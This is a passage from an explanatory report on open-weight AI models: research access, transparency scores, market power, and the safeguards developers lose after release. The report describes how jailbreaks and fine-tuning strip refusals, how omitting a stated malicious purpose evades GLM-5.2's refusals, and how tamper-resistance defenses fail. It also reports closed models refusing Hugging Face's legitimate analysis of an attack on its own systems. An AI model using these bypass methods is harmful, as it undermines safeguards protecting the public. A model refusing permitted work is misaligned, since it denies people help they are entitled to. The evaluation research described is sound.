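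### How much research uses public weights

Researchers use open-weight models slightly more than closed ones. In an audit by Dong and colleagues, 53.6% of papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8% used a closed model from one of the three big American developers. Many used both. The audit covers language research in general and doesn't separate out work on safety or reliability.

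*Modelpedia* (2026) comes closer to that work because it catalogs findings about how particular models behave and fail. It contains 1,026 findings from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most were correlational, meaning that researchers measured something and compared it across models or conditions without changing anything inside a model. Findings from changes to a model's internals came mostly from open models. But correlational findings were also common for open models, so access to the weights doesn't mean researchers will use them to look for causes.

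Miller and colleagues studied 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose research required model weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of these papers and examined a model's internals in 27%. In a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the replies. The percentages don't show how often research needs weights, since the first group contained only papers that needed them.

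Most of this work uses small models. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the median open-weight model had 8 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. This supports the reader who told Greenblatt that safety researchers mostly don't need the largest releases. But large models can fail in ways that small ones don't. One well-equipped laboratory could examine K3 and publish its findings, so a count of papers may understate the value of having the largest weights.

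### What the weights leave out

A model's weights contain no readable record of the text used in training. If that text included a test's questions and answers, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out, and its score will be too high. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even the basic validity of a model's test results therefore depends on some openness about the data. None of the open-weight models that Miller and colleagues studied had public pretraining data, the text used in the first stage of training. Testing a model on new questions can reveal that an old score was inflated, as in the hospital example, but it doesn't show what else was in the training data. Outsiders also need that data to tell whether a model exaggerates a bias in it or only reproduces the bias.

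Developers also commonly train models on human feedback, in which people rate or rewrite answers. This feedback changes the weights, but the weights do not contain the instructions the raters were given. An outsider may find that a model sounds confident when it is wrong, but be unable to learn whether raters rewarded confident answers.

Someone who tests K3's weights also learns little about a bank's chatbot built on K3. The bank may have fine-tuned the model, written its own instructions, added filters and connected the model to customer accounts. The bank can test the whole product, but its customers can't do that with only the original weights Moonshot published.

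Records of use are harder to obtain for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that runs a closed service can see what people ask and how the model replies. Anthropic, for example, has published findings from a million conversations with its Claude models. No developer could do the same for downloaded copies of its model, because they run on other people's machines. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models generally lack the user feedback and logs that help closed developers improve their models. Reliability critics want evidence of real-world failures, and publishing weights can scatter that evidence across thousands of organizations that have no duty to report it.

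### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

A developer could publish much of this missing information alongside the weights, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether companies do. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models, on topics from training data to use after release. Kapoor co-wrote the Index, so some of the people checking open-weight developers also support open weights.

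The five companies whose main model had public weights averaged 50 points out of 100, against about 35 for the eight others. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs account for that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have much more influence, averaged 30. The median was lower for the open-weight developers, at 32, than for the closed ones, at 37. Releasing the weights itself earns one of the 100 points.

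The scores by area show where public weights seem to help. The table gives the share of points that nine of the companies earned.

| Company | Weights | Total score | Basic facts about the model | Properties of training data | Risks | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Public | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Public | 66 | 75% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | Public | 32 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
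| Meta | Public | 31 | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Public | 26 | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

Every open-weight developer did well at disclosing basic facts such as the model's size and design, which people need to run it. OpenAI and Google disclosed none of these to the Index's standard. But Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about risks than DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba did. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 without publishing its model's weights.

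Open-weight developers can't know everything about how people use their models, but this only partly excuses the low scores, because for several questions Wan and colleagues gave the point to companies that said they lacked the information and named who held it.

No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and instructions needed to repeat the tests. Staff at the imaginary hospital would often have to guess how the developer reached 90%.

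The Index is a limited guide to the models now in dispute. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025 and doesn't include Moonshot, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did not respond to an invitation to take part. The Index also awards points for disclosing information, and what a company discloses can be wrong. Public weights let outsiders check some of those disclosures.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating models that anyone can modify, and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 through April 2026. The developers of only one family had followed all four approaches, and most had followed none. Outsiders therefore often have to run evaluations that the developer skipped, and they could do less of this without the weights.

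### What changes if safety depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor support open models, but their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* complicates the case for inspecting weights. They argue that whether a model is safe usually depends on who is using it, for what, and with what protections around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may only tell an employee about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not included in the request to the model. To refuse all such requests, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

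If they are right, a developer can't make a closed model safe just by training it to refuse bad requests, which removes one reason for keeping weights private. But outsiders can't show that an open model is safe by studying its weights either. It might do well in every laboratory test and still cause harm in a hospital where tired doctors accept its suggestions without checking them.

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse. They wrote that it does make sense to study models to understand the harm from relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and they cited an AI Democracy Projects investigation that found high rates of wrong answers about elections. Reliability critics can therefore accept the argument and still want to test models, and they should want to do so in the settings where people use them. Public weights help because a hospital or court can test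 the model on its own cases, though it still has to study how its staff act on the answers.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) is the proceedings of a San Francisco meeting on openness and safety that Columbia University co-organized. It described safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model, and called for more open safety research and tools covering every stage of development.

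Cullen O'Keefe objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's title in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends.

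The phishing example has also become less representative since 2024. A model that writes one email has little information about the crime, but an AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake web page and then breaks into the victim's account handles most of the evidence. Such an agent may have enough context to recognize an attack, so safeguards inside the model could do more than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Outsiders therefore have a stronger reason to test those safeguards, and developers lose more when users can remove them.

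### Using "open" as a label

Critics of the word "open" object that a company can publish a model's weights, keep the rest of its work secret and still earn a reputation for openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it tells the public a significant amount about its practices. It warns against assuming that a company that releases open models will also be transparent.

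Supporters of open models have found the same gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, requires. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code, and Ai2 publishes the same for Olmo.

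The label also has legal consequences. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, so a loose definition of "open" could excuse a company without giving the public much in return. Lawyers also disagree about whether open-source licenses can cover weights. These licenses depend on copyright, and RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) says it is unsettled whether copyright applies to weights. A newer license written for AI covers 19 Nvidia models, but it may not be approved as an open-source license.

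"Open-weight" is a more accurate label for these models, but outsiders still lack the training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing what they trained on, and they don't expect market forces to change this. Companies that publish their weights can face the same lawsuits as those that don't.

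## Whether open weights reduce the power of large AI companies

Many people support open weights because they don't want a handful of companies to control AI. A company without serious rivals can charge high prices. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can also decide how people may use it. And if it keeps its methods secret, it can stay ahead of potential competitors. Open weights affect prices, permitted uses and knowledge to very different degrees, so they may reduce one of these kinds of power without reducing the others.

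### Power over prices

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so only it and its partners sell the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it, unless the license forbids this. The hosts have no training costs to recover, and they all sell the same model, so competition should push the price down toward the cost of running the computers. A company that keeps its weights private then has to offer something clearly better or lose customers.

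*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter to check several of these steps. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. By then, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had one seller. But 137 open-weight models had only one host, so publishing the weights doesn't guarantee competition.

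Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports one developer's estimate that an hour of coding help cost about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek. But *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the same model can differ in quality, speed and availability from host to host, so the cheapest offer may be a bad one.

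In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla recorded as the first increase in an open-weight model's list price. DeepSeek's customers could at least look for another company hosting the same model, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models.

Customers switch models quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 62 leading models on OpenRouter. The typical model lost half its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and about four fifths of that loss went to newer models from other companies. But the market was growing so fast that a typical model still on sale a year later earned nearly as many dollars as before. OpenRouter attracts people who can switch by changing one line of code, and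 Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems to switch more slowly.

Many of these customers went from one closed model to another. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of the tokens (the fragments of text that sellers bill for) on OpenRouter. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and took over 95% of the revenue. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in those cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025, though they extrapolated from a platform with less than 1% of the market. They couldn't tell whether buyers wanted to avoid the trouble of switching, trusted familiar brands or disliked foreign models. Benchmarks may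 also miss qualities that customers care about, so part of the higher price may reflect a better product rather than market power.

Use of open-weight models has grown a lot since then. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the software company Databricks, whose business customers increased the open-weight share of their tokens from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models, a share it wants to raise to 70% within a year, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has begun sending some user requests to open-weight models.

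Estimates of the size of the shift vary by source. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) put the open-weight share at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in mid-2026. The open-weight share on OpenRouter had earlier risen from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fallen back to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed model for coding.

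Open-weight models account for a much larger share of AI use than of spending. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a service that passes requests from apps to AI models. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the service's tokens but received under 4% of the spending, while Anthropic received 61%. A survey of nearly 400 American companies by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found similar figures, 19% and 4%, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026).

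Open weights could have reduced the power of closed companies even with a low share of spending, because cheap products bring in little money. If open-weight models received 4% of Vercel's spending for 29% of the text, and the others received 96% for 71%, a token from an open-weight model would have cost about a tenth as much. The prices closed companies can still charge are better evidence of their power.

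Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, so work that cost $10 at the start of a year cost $2.90 at the end. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its V3 and R1 models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, and over the next eight weeks the posted prices of existing models barely moved. The decline came from new models that offered more for the same money. Both open-weight and closed developers released such models, so the decline can't be attributed to open weights alone.

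The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models can limit what closed companies charge without winning much of the market, because they give customers a cheap alternative. Tinder's chief technology officer said that today's best closed models can already handle about 90% of the company's tasks. Once an open-weight model can do the same, Tinder will have little reason to pay extra for those tasks. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices, and *State of AI* (2026) found that closed models attracted the high-value work on OpenRouter. Open weights seem to limit prices for routine work much more than prices for the hardest work, which brings in most of the money.

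### Who owns the chips and the clouds

Cheaper models don't necessarily weaken large companies as a group. Widder, Whittaker and West, who deeply distrust those companies, made this argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which Nature later accepted for publication. They wrote that building a large model takes computing power, data and labor that few organizations can afford. Even the nonprofit groups that publish everything usually rent their machines from a big technology company. Running a model for many users is also expensive, whatever the weights cost.

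Widder and colleagues also argued that companies can use openness to strengthen their position. A company whose model becomes the standard can shape the tools that others build around it, and outside developers improve those tools for free. They noted that many of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies that openness was supposed to challenge. They considered openness necessary for a fairer market, but not sufficient.

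The companies behind the July 2026 letter fit their account well. Nvidia, which organized it, sells chips, and Microsoft and Google rent out computers. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one on a rented server stops paying for the model but still pays for the server, whose owner has probably paid Nvidia. Artzi also sees a defensive benefit for Nvidia, since if many companies train and run models, none of them may grow strong enough to design its own chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* reached a compatible conclusion from investors' responses to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: open weights currently compete mainly with the models that companies sell, and much less with the services sold around them.

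Meta is a harder case. In October 2026 it launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta has no cloud business and makes no money directly from either model. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what companies gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half the costs, so companies must expect a reward later. That is consistent with a plan to dominate the market, but also with a wish to attract users or talented staff. Jamison and Yu inferred the expected reward from what companies did, which doesn't reveal what they plan.

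Widder and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology companies could build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. This is now only partly true. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 open-weight developers and 10 closed ones, and some of the strongest open-weight models now come from Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are much smaller than Google or Microsoft. But buyers spend most of their money on a few of these models. In Menlo's survey, 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models went to Chinese models, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi. Meta's Llama, the leading Western family, had 7%. The companies that host the models keep some of that money, so these percentages measure the models' popularity better than their developers' income.

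This makes the supply of strong open-weight models fragile. Anyone who has Kimi K3's weights can keep using K3, but they can't make Moonshot release the weights of its next model. Artzi asks who will pay for training if customers don't, and suspects that Chinese industrial policy will provide some of the money. If so, American companies that use these models to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic may instead depend on the Chinese government continuing to support the developers.

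Developers also need more than a copy of a model to make use of it. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure, which 27% mentioned. Professional developers' success rate in getting models into working products was 12 percentage points lower for open models than for closed ones. Larger companies had more success than smaller ones with closed models but not with open ones, so Mozilla blamed poor tools rather than a shortage of money.

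In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert predicted that the companies with the best models will form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. He expects open models to create more value in total, but to spread the revenue across many more companies. In that case, open weights would support many small firms without threatening the few largest.

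### Power over permitted uses

Open weights weaken a company's control over how its models are used much more than its control over prices. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reported. Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was. The government made the decision, but it only had to pressure one company to cut off all that company's customers. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept working.

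Companies with closed models may also have little reason to serve some people. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Mozilla gives both examples and stresses that none of these people had to ask permission.

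Companies that host open-weight models can set their own rules. A customer can then try another host, or buy the hardware to run the model if the work is important enough. The original developer also keeps some influence through the choices it made in building the model, which Widder and colleagues call "editorial". These choices affect what the model knows and how it answers. Fine-tuning can change some of this, but most customers will probably use the model largely as released.

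Catastrophic-risk advocates agree that publishing weights takes away companies' power to decide who uses their models and for what, and some object for that reason. A company that can unfairly cut off a small newspaper can also cut off someone planning an attack. A supporter of open weights can hope that competition will lower prices without helping criminals much, but removing a company's control over how its model is used frees legitimate users and attackers alike.

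### Power over knowledge of the technology

Companies share knowledge least of all, because most of those that publish weights keep their training data and much of their method private.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest why a company might find this trade attractive. By their estimates, a leading model loses about 96% of its share of revenue in a year, while the ability its developer carries into the next model loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value. A company that publishes the weights therefore gives away a model that will soon be out of date and keeps most of its longer-lasting ability.

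Publishing the data and code as well would give away more, but Widder and colleagues argue that anyone who wanted to build a model from them would still need the computers to do it. Full openness could help a well-funded university or a rival company build a competing model. It would help a small business much less, because a small business gains mainly from lower prices and freedom of use.

### Self-interest on both sides

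Critics of the closed companies say that talk of danger protects those companies' business. The companies do have a commercial interest in discouraging open models. Artzi thinks open models undermine the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's reached $965 billion in May 2026. Masnick points out that Anthropic had never published the weights of any of its models. Rules can also favor a closed company without mentioning open weights. If a model fails a safety test because its safeguards are weak, a closed company can add a filter to its service and try again, but an open-weight developer can't rely on a filter that users can remove.

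None of this shows that Anthropic's leaders hold their safety views because of money, and some evidence counts against it. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, yet they signed the July letter, although Masnick says they did so after their absence had become the main news about it. Anthropic has also supported state AI laws, and the tests Amodei proposed would apply to its own models.

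Supporters of open weights have just as much to gain. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run models, and Hugging Face depends on developers sharing theirs. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, which looked to Artzi like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. Academics need open models for their research. Artzi admits this is true of him, and he also works for Google DeepMind. The market figures come from interested parties too. Databricks and Vercel make money from companies that build with AI, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* has four authors, three of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon.

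If a company profits from a safety claim, that is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Artzi harshly criticizes the opportunism of everyone involved, but still writes that the safety reasons for keeping weights closed "are not invalid", and compares the choice to leaving a pistol on the table or locking it in a cabinet. Closed weights may not be perfectly secure, and the companies recommending them may profit from them, but open weights are still easier to obtain.

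Outsiders can check claims about open-weight models more easily than claims about closed ones. When Anthropic reports that a competitor's open-weight model is good at hacking, any qualified laboratory can download the model and repeat the test. To check a closed company's claim that its own safeguards work well, outsiders have to rely on whatever access the company gives them. A self-interested warning about an open-weight model is therefore worth testing before dismissing, while a self-interested assurance about a closed model deserves more suspicion because the company controls the evidence.

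### Spreading power without public weights

Publishing weights is one of several ways to spread power. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had done much more good than harm in most software and AI development. They argued for limits on the most capable models and proposed less risky ways to pursue many of the same goals, but admitted that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

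One of their suggestions is to release a model in stages, or to give deeper access to selected researchers, auditors and developers. This already happens on a modest scale, for example in programs that offer advanced models to certain security firms. It spreads the use of a model and some knowledge about it, but the company gives up very little control because it chooses who gets access and can withdraw it.

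Seger and colleagues also proposed democratic oversight, in which many more people would take part in decisions about how companies develop and govern AI. In principle, this directly addresses the complaint about permitted uses, because the public could help set the rules while the weights stayed private. It would shift power only if the public's decisions were binding, because a company that only consults people can ignore them when following their advice would be expensive. No leading AI company lets the public overrule its owners on what its models may do.

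Sharing AI companies' profits, through taxes or the companies' own promises, would let people benefit from AI without owning a model or knowing how to run one. But they would still have no say in what the models do, and they would depend on the companies staying profitable and keeping their promises. OpenAI's history suggests that such promises may not last. It began as a nonprofit meant to serve humanity, and Widder and colleagues trace how it became a for-profit business in partnership with Microsoft.

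Public ownership has at least one working example. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla describes trained its model on public supercomputers, so no company had to pay for it or could withdraw it. The consortium published everything, but another public owner could keep a dangerous model private and answer to voters for how people use it. That would move control from companies to a government, which wouldn't satisfy supporters of open weights who object to anyone having that much control.

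## What developers can no longer control after release

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what customers send, watch for suspicious use, close accounts, fix weaknesses and switch the model off. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't enforce any of these controls on people who download them. People who disagree about release mostly agree on this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) states that people can modify open-weight models however they like, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, and it lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making such models safer. Its coauthors include Hendrycks and Seger, who have warned about catastrophic risks, and Bommasani, who has argued for preserving openness.

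### The controls, one at a time

Developers train refusals into the weights, so a downloaded model also refuses harmful requests at first. But users can remove this behavior cheaply and with little expertise, and most people who want a model without refusals can download one that has already been altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offered thousands of these models, and that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had appeared. To prepare for this, OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that the release was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The public can learn more about an open-weight model from such a test than from a count of its refusals, though Özcan and colleagues object that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision to release gpt-oss.

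Downloaded weights don't include the programs that screen requests on a closed service, but whoever runs the model can add new ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules in plain language. Criminals have no reason to install such a filter, though a business such as a bank has good reason to.

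Whoever runs the model also becomes responsible for logging and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. If a customer of a closed service spends a week probing a power company's network, the service's staff may notice, close the account and warn the power company. If the same person runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer may never learn of the attack, and so be unable to warn anyone or find out which safeguards failed.

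A company can only ban people who have accounts with it. Many users of the largest open-weight models have accounts with the hosting companies that rent them the model. Hosts can screen requests and turn customers away, so some control over very large models moves to them. But a customer who loses one account can try another host, and a government's hackers can buy their own chips and run the model without a host.

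Testers regularly find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can respond by retraining it or adjusting its filters, and every customer gets the fix at once. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have, so an attacker can keep using whichever version is most useful.

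A company with a closed model can also withdraw it completely, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. People who fear catastrophe see the ability to switch a model off as a last defense. If Moonshot discovered that K3 was far more dangerous than it had thought, Hugging Face could delete the files and hosting companies could stop offering the model, but copies on private drives would remain.

### How closed models differ

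The controls on closed models fail too. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers can also open accounts under false names or resell their access, so what looks to the company like one paying user may be fifty people. If Amodei is right about industrial-scale distillation, account controls have failed to stop even very large operations. Weights can also leak. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers.

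The main difference between jailbreaking a closed model and removing the refusals from an open-weight one is how long the result lasts. The company that runs a closed model can fix the jailbreak and may also ban the attacker's account. Once someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the altered copy, anyone who downloads it can use it indefinitely. A closed company therefore has to keep finding and fixing jailbreaks to preserve its advantage. If it rarely checks its logs and leaves known jailbreaks open for months, its model is only slightly harder to misuse than an open-weight one.

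Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, they published the report for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and other attacks might work better on Claude.

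### Two tests of GLM-5.2

Two outside groups tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. One of them, the nonprofit SaferAI, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

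These refusal counts show what a model will do when asked, which is only part of the danger. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask for dual-use work, and a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to them. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when closed models refused to help it analyze an attack on its own systems. Refusals also prevented SaferAI from getting a complete hacking score for Opus 4.7 to compare with GLM-5.2's.

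The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, ran a more detailed evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers without adding any filters. They tested American models through the companies' paid services, with the safeguards ordinary customers face.

The testers sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The testers also gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models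 but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones.

CAISI's results help explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to the stated purpose of a request than to what the output could be used to do, so testers who leave out a malicious purpose will see fewer refusals, and attackers can leave it out too. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often can't detect harmful intent from a request.

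The assessment used small samples of thirty requests and ten tasks. The biology test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so a wrong answer could count as help. The American models had their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the models themselves. The comparison does match what users get, though Z.ai's own service might behave differently.

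The testers also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and only varied the wording of requests, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Once someone removes the refusals, what they can do with the model depends mostly on its capabilities. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the full set of browser-attack tasks, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. As open-weight models improve, their developers lose control of more dangerous systems with each release. CAISI found that Kimi K3, which came out a month after GLM-5.2, scored 32%.

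### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive changes to the weights. The most direct approach is tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model keep refusing harmful requests even after someone tries to retrain it. Dozens of teams have proposed methods, but most tested their own under conditions they chose. These teams often report that a defense withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, even the best last only several hundred steps.

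In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a common test. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses, using nine types of attack with many settings for each. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost much of its knowledge is less useful to a criminal.

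Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR, the most effective defense in this comparison, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but seriously damaged the model. Even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

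Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to three models, and none held against the full set of attacks. Careful adjustment helped against a much weaker attack, cutting one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful if the main worry is a customer who weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, and a few early tests on larger ones showed no sign that size helps.

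These defenses may fail because they block answers without removing the underlying knowledge from the model. A tampered model can still use what it learned in training to answer questions about a dangerous virus.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learns something, nobody can recover it just by removing the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by filtering biology out of training data. They listed technical terms that tend to appear in texts relevant to biological weapons and flagged every document that contained at least two. Their stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a small AI model to review flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

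O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, which stands in for truly dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version that didn't show the choices together.

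On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They were not noticeably worse at subjects outside biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the comparison defenses, which were added after training, had lasted. Filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the other defenses.

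Running ten thousand training steps isn't much of an obstacle. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think getting good training material would be harder. The people who built the biology questions and texts, along with related sets on other subjects, reported spending more than $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop many amateurs, but a well-funded group might manage it.

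The protection is much weaker when a user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Adding a second defense, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made them worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

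O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper can also read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring about a future model that could combine fifty papers into a plan and correct a beginner's mistakes than about a small model that mostly repeats what it has just read. The models in the study were also weak for their size, had no chatbot training and only answered test questions, so the study can't show how filtering would work in a model like K3.

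### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

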